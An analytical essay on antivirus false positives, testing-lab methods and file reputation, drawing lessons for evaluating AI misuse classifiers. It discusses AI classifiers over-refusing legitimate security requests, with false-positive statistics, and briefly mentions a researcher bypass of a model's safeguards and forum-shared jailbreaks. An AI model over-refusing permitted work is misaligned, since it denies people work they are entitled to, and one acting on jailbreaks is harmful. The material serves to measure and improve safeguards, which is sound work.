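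CrowdStrike published its analysis of the root cause that August. Falcon compares activity on a computer with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out, often several times a day. Earlier that year, CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of pattern to detect misuse of a Windows mechanism that programs use to communicate. Each pattern of this type had 21 fields, but the software on the customer's computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the last field of every pattern was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

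One of the patterns released on 19 July set a specific requirement for that field. Falcon tried to read the 21st value and went past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed. This part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows as a whole.

CrowdStrike wrote its program for checking new patterns on the wrong assumption that Falcon supplied 21 values. The earlier tests had used the wildcard, so they could not show the fault. The company trusted those tests, the checking program and several successful releases, and sent out the new patterns without first trying them on a running computer.

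CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Pattern updates bypassed those settings and went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in safe mode and delete a file by hand, often after entering a recovery key for an encrypted disk.

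Running the update on an ordinary Windows computer probably would have exposed the fault behind this outage. A larger clean set (a collection of known harmless files used to count false positives) would not have, because the outage was not a false positive; Falcon had not judged a harmless program to be malware.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It now sends pattern updates to a small group first, and to others only if no problems appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive updates. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, the programme through which it works with antivirus vendors, to release updates gradually to successive groups of computers and monitor the effects.

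### What a staged rollout can catch

A staged rollout means sending an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing breaks. It works only if the first group includes a machine that the update will break. If a fault affects a share *q* of all machines, and the vendor picks *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of machines with the fault | First group of 100 | First group of 1,000 | First group of 10,000 |
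| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If 0.5% of accounts means roughly 0.5% of computers, a fault on the scale of McAfee's would almost certainly show up in a group of 1,000 computers. A fault limited to one language version of Windows with certain patches might not, unless the vendor deliberately included such computers. A single failure may not be enough to reveal the fault, since computers crash for many reasons and somebody has to trace the crash to the update.

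The vendor also has to wait long enough for a fault to appear. Symantec's 2007 error became obvious only after a restart, and McAfee's 2006 error only during a manual or scheduled scan. Pausing a rollout for an hour might not have revealed either. After the 2010 incident, John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommended that companies at least test each update on their standard installation, including a reboot, as Prince reported.

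Delaying an update leaves machines exposed to the malware that the new definitions detect. Jason Miller of Shavlik Technologies told Prince that testing every update first might not be feasible for all companies, because vendors released several a day. Pescatore also suggested waiting a few hours to see whether anyone else reported trouble. The blogger Jason, who heard similar advice from McAfee's engineer, asked what would happen if everybody did that. If the vendor runs the rollout, some customers always go first, and the vendor can choose a varied group and watch it closely.

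### Rules, tests and destructive actions

Many commentators blamed haste. Pescatore thought antivirus companies had become less careful in order to work faster as malware multiplied, and Seltzer had made much the same complaint in 2006. The evidence is fairly indirect. McAfee and Microsoft wrote their faulty rules in response to particular threats, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' bypass. Such a rule is likely to fit the known attack well, while its author has had less time to learn what else it matches. But Symantec blamed a process that was years old, and CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 went unnoticed for months, so more time would not necessarily have helped either company.

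Unsuitable tests are a better-documented cause. At McAfee, Sophos and CrowdStrike, the tests gave staff a reason to release the update and probably made them more confident than they would have been without any tests. Seltzer pointed out that a company can run more tests in the same time by dividing them among more computers. How widely a company can test therefore depends largely on how much it spends, at least for faults that appear quickly.

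A list of critical files that the scanner was not allowed to remove would have helped most in the cases where it removed part of Windows. Such a list would probably have prevented McAfee's 2010 error and Symantec's 2007 error, if it included the right file versions. It would not have protected the Excel installations in 2006 or the third-party updaters that Sophos deleted, unless it also covered popular software outside Windows.

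Such a list has to identify files by their exact contents. After the 2010 incident, one of Bruneau's readers set VirusScan to ignore any file named svchost.exe. That would prevent the false alarm, but malware could then escape scanning by using the same name. A list of hashes avoids this problem, but the vendor must update it whenever Microsoft patches a file and include hashes for every language version.

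Even quarantine gives little protection to a file that Windows needs in order to start, because the user may be unable to reach the restore button. Pescatore argued that VirusScan should have displayed a warning before it moved svchost.exe. A warning might have saved many computers in 2010, but it would also give real malware more time to act, and most office workers could not judge whether the alarm was correct. Where a clean copy of a suspect system file is available, it would be better to replace the file, as McAfee's repair tool did after the damage had occurred.

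Rollback, a return to the previous version of an update, has to work on a computer that is already malfunctioning. McAfee's management tool in 2010 and Sophos's updater in 2012 both failed on such computers. A vendor can keep the last working version on the computer and restore it automatically after repeated crashes. Microsoft has since added quick machine recovery to Windows 11. If a computer cannot start normally, this feature can connect it to the internet from its repair environment and download a fix.

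### What the record leaves out

Faulty updates that testers caught before release seldom leave a public record, so case reports can show how a safeguard failed but not how often it worked. McAfee's test environment may have stopped dozens of bad DATs, or very few, before somebody altered it.

Disastrous updates appear to have been rare. If McAfee numbered its DATs consecutively, it released about 1,240 between the Excel error and the svchost.exe error. Two notorious failures in that many updates would be roughly 1 in 600, although IEEE Spectrum recalled another false positive problem in 2008. Smaller mistakes, such as a false alarm on a small company's accounting program, were evidently far more common but probably didn't make the news. Andrew Plato, who ran a security firm, told CRN in 2006 that vendors released signatures with false positives all the time.

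Vendors' own explanations may also be incomplete, since a company facing angry customers and lawsuits has reasons to be careful about what it says. The Register reported that at least two people or organisations had sued Symantec within weeks of its 2007 error. The reports cover only the harm from faulty updates. Nobody knows how many computers malware infected while a more careful vendor was still testing its definitions, so these cases cannot establish how long a vendor should wait before releasing an update.

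## Laboratory tests: scoring detection against false alarms

A scanner that flagged every file would detect all malware, so a detection score means little without a count of false alarms. Testing laboratories measure both by running products on a set of known malware and a set of clean files. They know which files are malicious, and they can test every product on the same files.

### How AV-Comparatives counts false alarms

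According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), the Austrian laboratory collects the files for its clean set independently of the vendors, then scans and runs them just as it does malware. No collection can include every legitimate program, so the laboratory treats the result as a relative measure. A product with 15 false alarms is probably more prone to them than a product with two, although both will make mistakes on other files. Several false alarms within one application count as one.

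For each false alarm, AV-Comparatives estimates how many people use the file. Level 1 means fewer than a hundred users, level 2 hundreds, level 3 thousands, level 4 tens of thousands, and level 5 hundreds of thousands or millions. Level 5 cases rarely appear in the test because vendors have usually already put such files on an allowlist, or they fix the mistake very quickly. McAfee withdrew its faulty 2010 update within hours, so a test run at one point in the year would almost certainly have missed it.

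The levels are for information only, and the score depends on the number of false alarms. A product can have up to ten without penalty, and if its malware protection is in the top group, it gets the highest award, Advanced+. The same product gets Advanced with 11 to 20 false alarms, Standard with 21 to 40, and Tested, the lowest award, with more than 40.

Some vendors argue that a file shouldn't count as a false alarm because it is too new to be on their allowlist, it is an old version, few of their customers have it or no customer has complained. Others point to a bug in the program or a gap in its licence agreement, or argue that it must be malware because other antivirus products flag it. AV-Comparatives generally rejects these arguments, saying that if vendors applied them consistently, almost every clean program would count as malware at some point. An AI company could make several of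 the same excuses. A lack of complaints would be especially weak evidence, since a programmer can rephrase a blocked request or switch to another model without telling anyone.

### Did more false alarms buy more detection?

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered 20 home products in March 2026. The laboratory scanned 10,000 malware samples with each product, then ran any that the scans had missed, to see whether the product would stop them in action. These are the results for eight of the products:

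| Product | Malware found by online scan | Malware stopped in total | False alarms | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaspersky | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Trend Micro | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 | Tested |
| Fortect | 99.1% | 99.95% | 10 | Advanced+ |
| McAfee | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 | Advanced |
| F-Secure | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 | Advanced |
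| K7 | 95.1% | 99.59% | 24 | Tested |
| Panda | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 | Tested |

Products with more false alarms did not generally protect better. The 11 products with ten or fewer false alarms missed an average of 13 of the 10,000 samples, while the nine with more than ten missed an average of 30. Panda had by far the most false alarms and missed 83 samples, while Kaspersky missed three.

The two errors still trade off when a vendor changes the threshold of a given scanner, but Kaspersky's product is better than Panda's at telling malware from clean files. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between three products that use Avira's engine. Fortect had ten false alarms and missed five samples, while F-Secure and TotalAV each had 19 false alarms and missed two samples. F-Secure and TotalAV may have caught three more samples by accepting nine more false alarms, but a difference of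 three in 10,000 could easily be chance.

McAfee's more aggressive scan found more malware than Kaspersky's, but McAfee also had 12 more false alarms. Kaspersky caught up when the laboratory ran the samples that the scans had missed, and both products stopped 9,997 of the 10,000 samples overall.

The counts can change a lot between rounds. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), Microsoft had 27 false alarms and K7 had eight, so the two roughly changed places within six months. Kaspersky had the fewest in both rounds and Panda the most, with 85 in September. A single round therefore seems enough to identify the extremes, but not to rank the products in between. Of Microsoft's 27 detections, 25 had names ending in "ml", which apparently marks detections by a machine-learned model. If so, changes to a few models could explain most of the improvement.

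### Weighing a false alarm by the harm it does

Under AV-Comparatives' published table, a product receives no penalty for ten false alarms, whether they are on obscure utilities or parts of Windows. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and laboratories, objected to plain counts of this kind. Its *Guidelines to False Positive Testing* (2016) recommended rating each false alarm by how critical the file is, how many people have it and how easily they can recover it. The examples of files critical to the system include svchost.exe, which McAfee's scanner had removed in 2010. AMTSO wanted the scale to be non-linear, so that a mistake on such a file would count far more than one on an ordinary program.

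AV-Comparatives had tried part of this idea in March 2010. It sent vendors the hashes of 11 clean files and asked them to rate how widespread and how important each one was, without consulting each other. Seven vendors took part, and the work took them between 20 minutes and six hours. AV-Comparatives concluded that their answers did not agree for seven of the 11 files. One file belonged to a program that about 150,000 people used to get online through a mobile provider. Two vendors rated its prevalence high or very high, three rated it low or very low, and two had no data. Vendors see only their own customers' computers, and this program often started before the computer had an internet connection to report it.

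The experiment also showed that the term "recoverable" can be misleading. One of the files was part of a German encyclopaedia's copy protection. If a scanner quarantined it and the user then tried to open the encyclopaedia, the program required its serial number again, even after the file was restored. Andreas Clementi of AV-Comparatives no longer had the number and wrote off the €100 program.

AV-Comparatives defends the plain count by arguing that a loose rule that wrongly flags a rare file may later flag a popular one. This is plausible, but AV-Comparatives gives no data on whether products with many minor false alarms are more likely to have serious ones later. McAfee's 2010 failure depended on an altered test environment, which a count of false alarms on old utilities would hardly have revealed.

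### AV-TEST's long study and the VB100 pass rule

Starting in January 2015, AV-TEST ran a 14-month trial of 19 antivirus products for home users and 14 for businesses, using 7.7 million clean files. With each product running, it also visited about 7,000 harmless websites, and it installed and used legitimate programs to see whether the product would interfere.

No product wrongly blocked a website. F-Secure's business product had 49 false alarms on files, the most of any business product but half as many as the worst home product, and Sophos's business product had two. Avira's and Kaspersky's home products made no mistakes in any part of the trial. Other products wrongly flagged common programs, including Notepad++ and WinRAR.

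The results varied more when AV-TEST installed and used software. Comodo's home product wrongly blocked actions 29 times in 280 tests, or about 10%. In the file scans, it flagged at most 98 of the 7.7 million files, since no home product flagged more than that. Its false positive rate was therefore at least 8,000 times as high in the installation and use tests as in the file scans.

Virus Bulletin, a British security publisher that also tests products, runs a simpler test called VB100. A product passes if it detects at least 75% of the malware and wrongly flags at most 0.05% of the clean files, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. The test covers only scanning and does not run the samples, so it can use many more of them than a test that does.

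The size of the clean set matters because false alarms are rare. If a product's actual false positive rate is at the 0.05% limit, a test with 100 clean files has a 95% chance of finding no false alarms. A test with 100,000 clean files, the number given in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, would find 50 on average.

The limit used to be stricter. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* records that a product once had to get through 480,000 clean files without a single false alarm. Even a product that wrongly flagged only one clean file in 480,000 on average would have failed about 63% of the time. Virus Bulletin first raised the limit to 0.01% and later to 0.05%. The present limit is about 40 times the highest false alarm rate in AV-TEST's file scans, so it looks generous, although the two laboratories use different files.

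Vendors volunteer for VB100 and pay for it. They cannot withdraw a product or suppress the result once a public test has begun, but they can buy a private test beforehand, so a vendor that expects to fail can skip the public one. Virus Bulletin's current test plan (2025) gives vendors at least a week after each test to dispute the findings.

### The files that laboratories leave out

All three laboratories avoid files that are neither clearly malicious nor clearly harmless. According to AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows*, the laboratory removes remote administration software, password recovery programs and commercial keyloggers from its clean set to count only unambiguous false positives. AV-Comparatives does not count alarms on cracks and key generators, which get round software licences, or on other "highly questionable tools". It also keeps controversial software out of its malware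 collection, as its *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* explains. An earlier version of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* allowed a vendor to dispute a false positive by arguing that the file was "greyware", and Virus Bulletin could then drop the file from the set.

The laboratories have a good reason for this, since there is often no agreed answer. AMTSO gives the example of VNC, a remote-control program. An alarm is a false positive if the user installed VNC knowingly, but arguably correct if malware installed it secretly, even though the program is the same. Key generators aren't strictly malicious either, but many corporate customers want their scanner to remove them.

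Leaving out these files also means a vendor faces no penalty for blocking them. A scanner could flag every password recovery tool and still get a perfect result on AV-TEST's clean files. Technicians who use such tools would find the product much less accurate than its score suggests.

This gap is tolerable for antivirus products because most people rarely need such software. The same exclusion in tests of AI misuse classifiers would remove most of the cases worth testing. Security staff routinely ask for help writing an exploit for a known flaw or testing a network's passwords, and these requests are the equivalent of the VNC file. A test limited to unambiguously harmless requests would consist largely of ordinary coding, where classifiers already make few mistakes. AI companies would therefore do better to copy the format of antivirus tests but use different rules for choosing test cases.

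AMTSO suggests letting testers include ambiguous files if they check them properly and identify them as a separate group, so that readers can decide how much these files matter. AMTSO also considers how a product labels a file. Labelling a file-transfer server as "riskware" is correct, but labelling it as a trojan is a false positive.

### What a public test of AI classifiers would need

As of early December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a test that scores AI companies' own misuse classifiers on both detection and false alarms. Campbell and colleagues note that most research benchmarks of refusals do not count false positives.

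The closest equivalent is SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a plan for testing AI firewalls, which companies install around their own AI applications. Of its 32 scenarios, 24 are attacks and eight check whether the firewall blocks legitimate business use. The attacks are mainly attempts to manipulate the application or extract confidential data from it. The test could show whether a firewall disrupts a company's customer service assistant, but it would provide little evidence about whether Fable 5 wrongly refuses a malware analyst. SecureIQLab does not seem to have released results yet.

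*NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that NSS Labs, another testing company, has published a white paper on testing AI guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. According to an NSS Labs press release, the test method has eight parts, and the one closest to false positives is "policy enforcement accuracy". The release emphasises the hundreds of thousands of attack variations in the test.

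**The test would use a secret set of harmless requests, replaced after each round.** If AI companies knew the requests, they could train their classifiers to let those through. AMTSO similarly recommends a constant supply of fresh clean files, because vendors quickly add common ones to their allowlists. Secrecy is harder to maintain with an AI model because the company's servers receive every request during the test, so the tester could use each request in only one round. The tester could then show the company its classifier's mistakes, as Virus Bulletin does, without compromising the next test.

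Requests used to test an AI misuse classifier for false positives should come from real work. AMTSO advises against writing new programs just to test antivirus scanners for false positives, and it warns that a scanner may flag a clean file just because the tester gave it an odd name or put it in an unusual folder. A single sentence typed into an empty conversation is similarly unnatural. Programmers and security staff could agree to record whole sessions, including the code and documents the model reads, with confidential details removed.

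The harmless requests would also need to come from separate accounts. AMTSO cautions that some antivirus products flag files more readily once they have found malware, so mixing clean and malicious files can change the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra likewise refuses more readily for accounts that the company considers higher risk. If a tester sent both kinds of request from one account, the harmful ones might cause the model to refuse more of the harmless ones. Repeating the harmless requests from an account with a long history of security work would help show how much that history matters.

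Security requests need a separate score from ordinary coding requests because an average over both would hide the difference in their false positive rates. The two groups also need different sample sizes. If a classifier blocks none of 3,000 harmless coding requests, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 0.1%. Alfano and colleagues found a rate of 5.73% on harmless security requests at one threshold. At that rate, 1,000 requests would yield about 57 false positives, enough for a reasonable estimate.

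Someone also has to decide which security requests are harmless. In a benchmark of how well AI models find flaws in code, AWS moved any sample that reviewers disagreed about into an unscored pool, so a mistaken challenge could remove a sample from scoring but never give it a wrong label. For misuse classifiers, an unscored pool would fill with the same dual-use cases that antivirus laboratories exclude. The tester could instead publish how often each company blocks the disputed requests, without calling those blocks errors.

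AMTSO's distinction between mistakes and policy would also help here. If an email program blocks all executable attachments under a rule its user chose, AMTSO would report those blocks separately. Anthropic's block on penetration testing is also a policy, but Anthropic chose it, not the customer. A fair test would still report such blocks, separately from classifier errors, because the tester's customers need to know what work the model will refuse.

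AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if the product raises too many false alarms. In March 2026, F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but received only the second-highest award because of their 19 false alarms. Eight of the 20 products received a lower award than their protection alone would have earned. The award therefore gives buyers some information about false positives even if they look at nothing else. If an AI test reported false positives only in an appendix, companies could advertise just the share of attacks they block.

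The test must include harmful requests too, because a model with no safeguards would produce no false positives. The penalty for a false positive should also depend on what happens to the user. VB100 records only whether a product intervened, but an AI company may answer with a weaker model, refuse the request or suspend the account. A tester can observe these outcomes directly, so they are easier to score than the prevalence of a file.

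With fixed limits, a tiny difference can decide the award. Fortect got the top award in March with ten false alarms and would have lost it with one more. A single score that subtracts points for each error would avoid this, but the tester would have to choose how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. A limit on false positives also implies a judgement about how serious the two errors are, but a reader can easily ignore it and look at the two error rates. The first limit for security requests would be partly a guess, and the laboratory would probably have to revise it, as Virus Bulletin has done twice.

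## Field data: allowlists and file reputation

Laboratories test scanners on files already labeled clean or malicious. Most files on customers' computers have no label, but an antivirus company can often tell who published a file, when it first appeared and how many computers have it. This information helps the company clear harmless files that a signature or a learned model would otherwise flag, though it helps much less with new or rare files.

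### Two uses of an allowlist

Antivirus companies use allowlists partly to suppress false alarms on known files, and they get many of these files' hashes from software makers. According to Kaspersky's *The wonders of allowlists (as opposed to denylists)*, the company's list covers about a billion files, and nearly 450 partners tell it what is in their updates before releasing them. AVG has analysts check the programs that developers submit and adds the clean ones to its approved set.

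VirusTotal (2015), a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products, tried sharing such a list across the industry. Microsoft supplied data on the files in its catalogue, and VirusTotal alerted an antivirus company whenever its product flagged one of them. Within a week, the alerts had led to fixes for more than 6,000 false positives. Any antivirus company can obtain Microsoft's programs, so the number suggests that allowlists had large gaps even for Microsoft, the most important publisher on Windows.

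An allowlist can also replace detection by letting only listed programs run, which security staff call default deny. The *Guide to Application Whitelisting* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a public kiosk that needs only a web browser. Microsoft describes default deny as relatively straightforward on shop tills and call centre computers, which do the same work every day.

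A gap in an allowlist does far more harm under default deny, because the user can't run a program that is missing from the list. If the list only suppresses false alarms, the missing program gets an ordinary scan and will probably pass. AV-TEST's *Kaspersky Whitelisting Database Test* (2013), which Kaspersky commissioned, found that the company's list included 91% of 4.7 million older clean files, but only 50% of 253,000 clean files on the day AV-TEST discovered them. Some of the missing files were text or media files, which an allowlist doesn't need to cover.

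Updates cause the same problem, because a new version of a program has a new hash. NIST warns that a computer may block a security patch as unknown software. Administrators can avoid this by trusting everything from a particular publisher or update program, but then old versions with known security flaws can also run. NIST also says organisations should expect to need dedicated staff for this work.

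Allowlists and file reputation cause the most trouble for programmers, who create a new program each time they compile their code. Windows 11 has a form of default deny called Smart App Control, which allows unsigned code to run only if Microsoft's cloud service identifies it as trustworthy. Eric Lawrence, who works on Defender at Microsoft, writes in text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026) that it works well for most consumers but causes too much friction for developers and businesses, who often use unsigned or uncommon code. Windows therefore starts by observing how somebody uses the computer and switches the feature on only if it seems suitable. Until April 2026, anyone who switched it off, such as a developer who needed to run one program, could not switch it on again.

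### What a signature proves

Code signing lets a publisher vouch for new files without sending each hash to an antivirus company. The publisher computes the program's hash and signs it with a private key, a number that only the publisher should have. A company called a certificate authority checks who the publisher is and issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to the matching public key. Windows uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the program and that nobody has changed it since.

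A digital signature doesn't show that a program is safe. Microsoft's *Be a real security pro* explains that most signed malware carried certificates bought from a certificate authority. SecurityWeek reported that McAfee had more than 8 million suspicious signed programs in its database by the end of 2013, three times as many as before.

A signature is still useful because it connects a publisher's files to each other. SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that checks downloaded programs, records a reputation for each file hash and each certificate. A new version of a signed program can inherit its certificate's reputation, whereas an unsigned one starts with none. From about 2013 to 2019, SmartScreen gave a good reputation to any file signed with an "extended validation" certificate, according to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024). Every certificate now has to build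 its own reputation.

Lawrence gives an example of what happens when Windows doesn't accept a file's signature. A Microsoft employee downloaded Adobe's Acrobat installer and got a warning that the publisher was unknown and the file uncommon. Adobe had inserted different data into the signature area of each download. Windows normally allows this, but a stricter setting on the employee's computer made it treat the file as unsigned. SmartScreen then had only the hash to go on, and because each download had a different hash, the installer for a widely used program looked new.

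### How Polonium scored files

Symantec began using Polonium in August 2010 to estimate whether a file was malicious based on which computers had it. A computer with known malware may well have other, unidentified malware, while a file found on many well-kept computers is probably harmless.

In *Polonium* (2011), Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues built a graph from three years of data volunteered by Symantec's customers. It had 48 million machines, 903 million files and 37 billion links, each connecting a file to a machine that had it. Every file and machine started with a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that it was good. Files that Symantec's analysts had identified as clean started at 0.99, and those identified as malware started at 0.01. An unidentified file started with a higher score if more machines had it. Symantec calculated each machine's starting score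 with a secret formula based on how people used the machine and how it behaved.

Polonium then passed scores along the links, using a method called belief propagation. In simplified form, a machine with score *r* sends each of its files the message

$$m = (0.5+\varepsilon)\,r + (0.5-\varepsilon)(1-r)$$

where ε sets how strongly the quality of a machine reflects on its files. A file with starting score *p* combines the messages from all its machines into a new score:

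$$\text{score} = \frac{p\prod m_i}{p\prod m_i + (1-p)\prod (1-m_i)}$$

Chau and colleagues set ε to 0.001, so a single machine hardly affects a file's score, but a popular file is on thousands of machines and their effects add up. When they tried updating machine scores from file scores in the same way, the machine scores swung too much, so they fed the file scores into the secret formula for machine scores instead. The two steps then repeat, each using the latest scores from the other.

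A toy example with three machines shows the effect. Machines A and B start at 0.9 and machine C at 0.5. A and B both have an invoicing program, while C has a known trojan and a small utility. The invoicing program and the utility are unidentified, so both start at 0.5. To make the changes visible, the example sets ε to 0.4, keeps the trojan at 0.01, and replaces the secret formula with the average score of the files on a machine.

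| File | Found on | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoicing program | A and B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Known trojan | C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Small utility | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

On the first pass, A and B each send a message of 0.82, and together these raise the invoicing program's score to 0.95. C sends 0.5, which changes nothing. C's score then falls to about 0.26, the average of 0.01 and 0.50, so on the second pass it sends 0.30 and the utility's score drops to 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the utility now counts as malware.

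If the utility is harmless and its developer's machine happened to be infected with the trojan, Polonium would have produced a false positive because the two files were on the same machine. If machine B also had the utility, the utility's score after two passes would be 0.76 and it would not be flagged. When a file is on few machines, each one strongly affects its score.

Polonium showed the same weakness on rare files when Chau and colleagues tested it on a tenth of the identified files, which they had withheld. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 87% of the malware among files found on at least four machines, and 94% among those on at least 32. For files on two or three machines, it detected only 48% after one pass, which they considered too low to be usable.

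About 850 million of the 903 million files, or 94%, appeared on only one machine. Some of these were malware that changes itself for each victim, according to Chau and colleagues, but others were legitimate. For example, when Windows optimises Microsoft's .NET programs, it can produce a slightly different file on each computer. Rarity is therefore weak evidence of harm, and Chau and colleagues suggested answering "unknown" for a file that only a few machines have reported.

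A false positive rate of 1% is also nearly 800 times the worst rate in AV-TEST's file scans. With that many false positives, Symantec could not have used Polonium alone to decide which files to delete, and it relied on its other detection methods to correct most of the mistakes. In a separate check on files that customers were encountering, Symantec's experts found that adding Polonium to the company's existing methods raised the detection rate by ten percentage points.

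*Guilt by Association* describes a later system, Aesop, that links files directly if they often appear together on the same machines. It detected 99.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.01%. This appears to be a large improvement over Polonium, though the two systems were tested on different files. Aesop still can't link a file to others until it has appeared alongside them.

### How people answered SmartScreen's warnings

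SmartScreen began using reputation to assess downloads in Internet Explorer 9, which Microsoft released in beta in 2010. Microsoft's *Stranger Danger* explained that people had previously seen a warning for almost any file they downloaded and usually ignored it. SmartScreen removed the warning for programs with an established reputation and showed a more specific one for the rest.

Microsoft's *SmartScreen® Application Reputation in IE9* reports that about 1 in 14 downloaded programs later turned out to be malware. About 90% of downloads no longer caused a warning, and a typical user saw two warnings a year. Depending on the day, 25% to 70% of the programs that caused a warning were later confirmed as malware. An earlier Microsoft post, *SmartScreen® Application Reputation* from March 2011, gave a range of 25% to 40%.

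When the program was malware, users deleted it or chose not to run it 95% of the time. In one attack with hundreds of thousands of downloads, SmartScreen warned people from the start. Antivirus products and lists of malicious websites blocked the program only after 11 hours, when the attack was past its peak. By then, 99% of the Internet Explorer 9 users who had tried to download the program had heeded the warning.

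Axelsson worried that people stop trusting an alarm when half of its alerts are false. On some days, up to three quarters of SmartScreen's warnings were about programs that nobody later confirmed as malware, yet users evidently still took the warnings seriously. Microsoft attributes this to how rarely the warnings appeared, which seems plausible. The share of false alarms may matter less to someone who sees only two warnings a year.

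However, the 95% figure covers only malware. Microsoft concluded that users had become much better at telling malware from legitimate downloads, but it published no figure for how often they abandoned harmless programs. If users abandoned 95% of those too, the warning made them more cautious without helping them tell the difference.

### Why an unknown file gets a warning

SmartScreen blocks files that Microsoft knows to be malicious. For an unknown file, it warns that the file is uncommon and asks the user to confirm, without classifying the file as malware. Lawrence distinguishes the two cases in text/plain's *Security Software False Positives*.

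Microsoft's figures show why deleting unknown programs would be a bad response. On a day when 25% of unknown programs are malware, 100 downloads would include 25 malicious programs. If users heed the warning for 95% of those, it stops about 24 and still lets users run the 75 other programs. Deleting all 100 would stop about one more malicious program but destroy 75 that were probably harmless.

The user may also know something that Microsoft doesn't, such as whether an unusual file is a program they just bought from a small company or came from an offer of free films. Deleting the file would ignore this information. It would also prevent new programs from gaining a reputation, since SmartScreen relies on data from people who download them.

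### Stolen keys

An allowlist that trusts a publisher's signature also trusts anyone else who can use the publisher's private key. Bit9 sold default-deny software to the US government and at least 30 of the Fortune 100 companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that this software trusted anything signed by Bit9 itself. Attackers broke into Bit9's network and used one of its signing certificates to sign malware, which reached at least three customers. Bit9 admitted that it had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

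KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) reports that the attackers got in through a web server in July 2012. That month an employee started a virtual machine holding an old signing certificate that Bit9 had not actively used since January. Bit9 learned of the breach only on 29 January 2013, from an outsider, and later shared hashes of some 33 files the attackers had signed. Harry Sverdlove, its chief technology officer, described the attack as "a campaign using us" rather than one against Bit9.

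Silicon UK reported that other security tools eventually caught the malware that Bit9's software had let through, which is a good argument for continuing to scan trusted files. If an allowlist overrides every other check, malware signed with one stolen key gets through on every machine that uses the list.

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, carried valid signatures made with the credentials of two unrelated software companies. HiKit, which the attackers planted at Bit9, had earlier appeared with a certificate apparently stolen from the games company YNK Japan. According to Microsoft, malware signed with stolen or badly protected credentials was relatively rare after Stuxnet. The Bit9 case suggests that attackers reserve this tactic for well-defended targets.

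Stolen signing keys also cause false positives. When a security company stops trusting a certificate that was used to sign malware, the publisher's legitimate programs lose their reputation too. Removing trust higher in the certificate chain affects many publishers at once, as when Defender mistakenly removed DigiCert's root certificates.

### Harmless programs without a record

Most of the developers who commented on Microsoft's March 2011 post were unhappy. SmartScreen advised customers against running one company's tax software, even though the Canadian tax authority had certified it for eight years. The warning disappeared soon after the company switched to another certificate and obtained a Windows 7 logo, Microsoft's compatibility mark. The company credited the logo, but the new certificate or further downloads could equally have been the reason.

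Others had no such remedy. Makers of browser extensions couldn't apply for the logo, and developers of free software complained that they had no income to pay for a certificate. One developer pointed out that a program could hardly become common while Internet Explorer discouraged people from downloading it. Based on the reports it had received, Microsoft said warnings on legitimate new software were rare. But it also reported that 96% of warnings were for unsigned programs, so the burden fell mainly on developers who didn't sign their code.

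Some harmless programs will never become common. Lawrence notes that software a company writes for its own staff may not have enough users to build a reputation, although administrators can exempt the site employees download it from. He advises everyone else to sign the program and wait. Microsoft has never published how many downloads a program needs to build a reputation, and as of September 2026 developers had no official way to look up their reputation.

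The same weakness is more serious in Smart App Control, which blocks files instead of warning users. On a Microsoft support forum in early 2026, a software maker complained that the feature regularly blocked its program files and that switching it off seemed to be the only solution. A company that sells certificates replied that even validly signed files could be blocked until enough people had installed them. This reply goes further than Lawrence's account, in which the cloud service checks the reputation of unsigned files, so the cause of these blocks is unclear.

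### What an AI provider could give a reputation to

Polonium was of little use for files found on fewer than four machines, and most requests to an AI model occur only once. A request's hash would therefore be as uninformative as the hash of a newly compiled, unsigned program. Repetition would not show that a request is harmless either, because a jailbreak that thousands of people copy from a forum would be far more common than an ordinary question about a bug.

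Some of the material around a request does recur. Thousands of programmers may have the same unmodified file from a popular open-source project, and Anthropic's Fable classifiers screen files that the model reads. A provider could allowlist such files by hash so that their contents alone wouldn't trigger a block. It would still have to judge what the user wants to do with them, since an attacker can ask the model to find an exploitable flaw in a clean file.

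Default deny would suit an AI system with a narrow purpose, much as it suits a kiosk. A chatbot that only answers questions about bills could refuse everything else with little harm to customers. A general coding assistant is more like a developer's computer, where unfamiliar material is normal.

For a general assistant, reputation has to attach to something that lasts longer than one request. Accounts, organisations and code projects can all build up a record, as a certificate does. AI companies' identity checks give some users a better starting reputation, as extended validation certificates once did. Attackers would then have a reason to steal trusted accounts, so requests from those accounts would still need screening.

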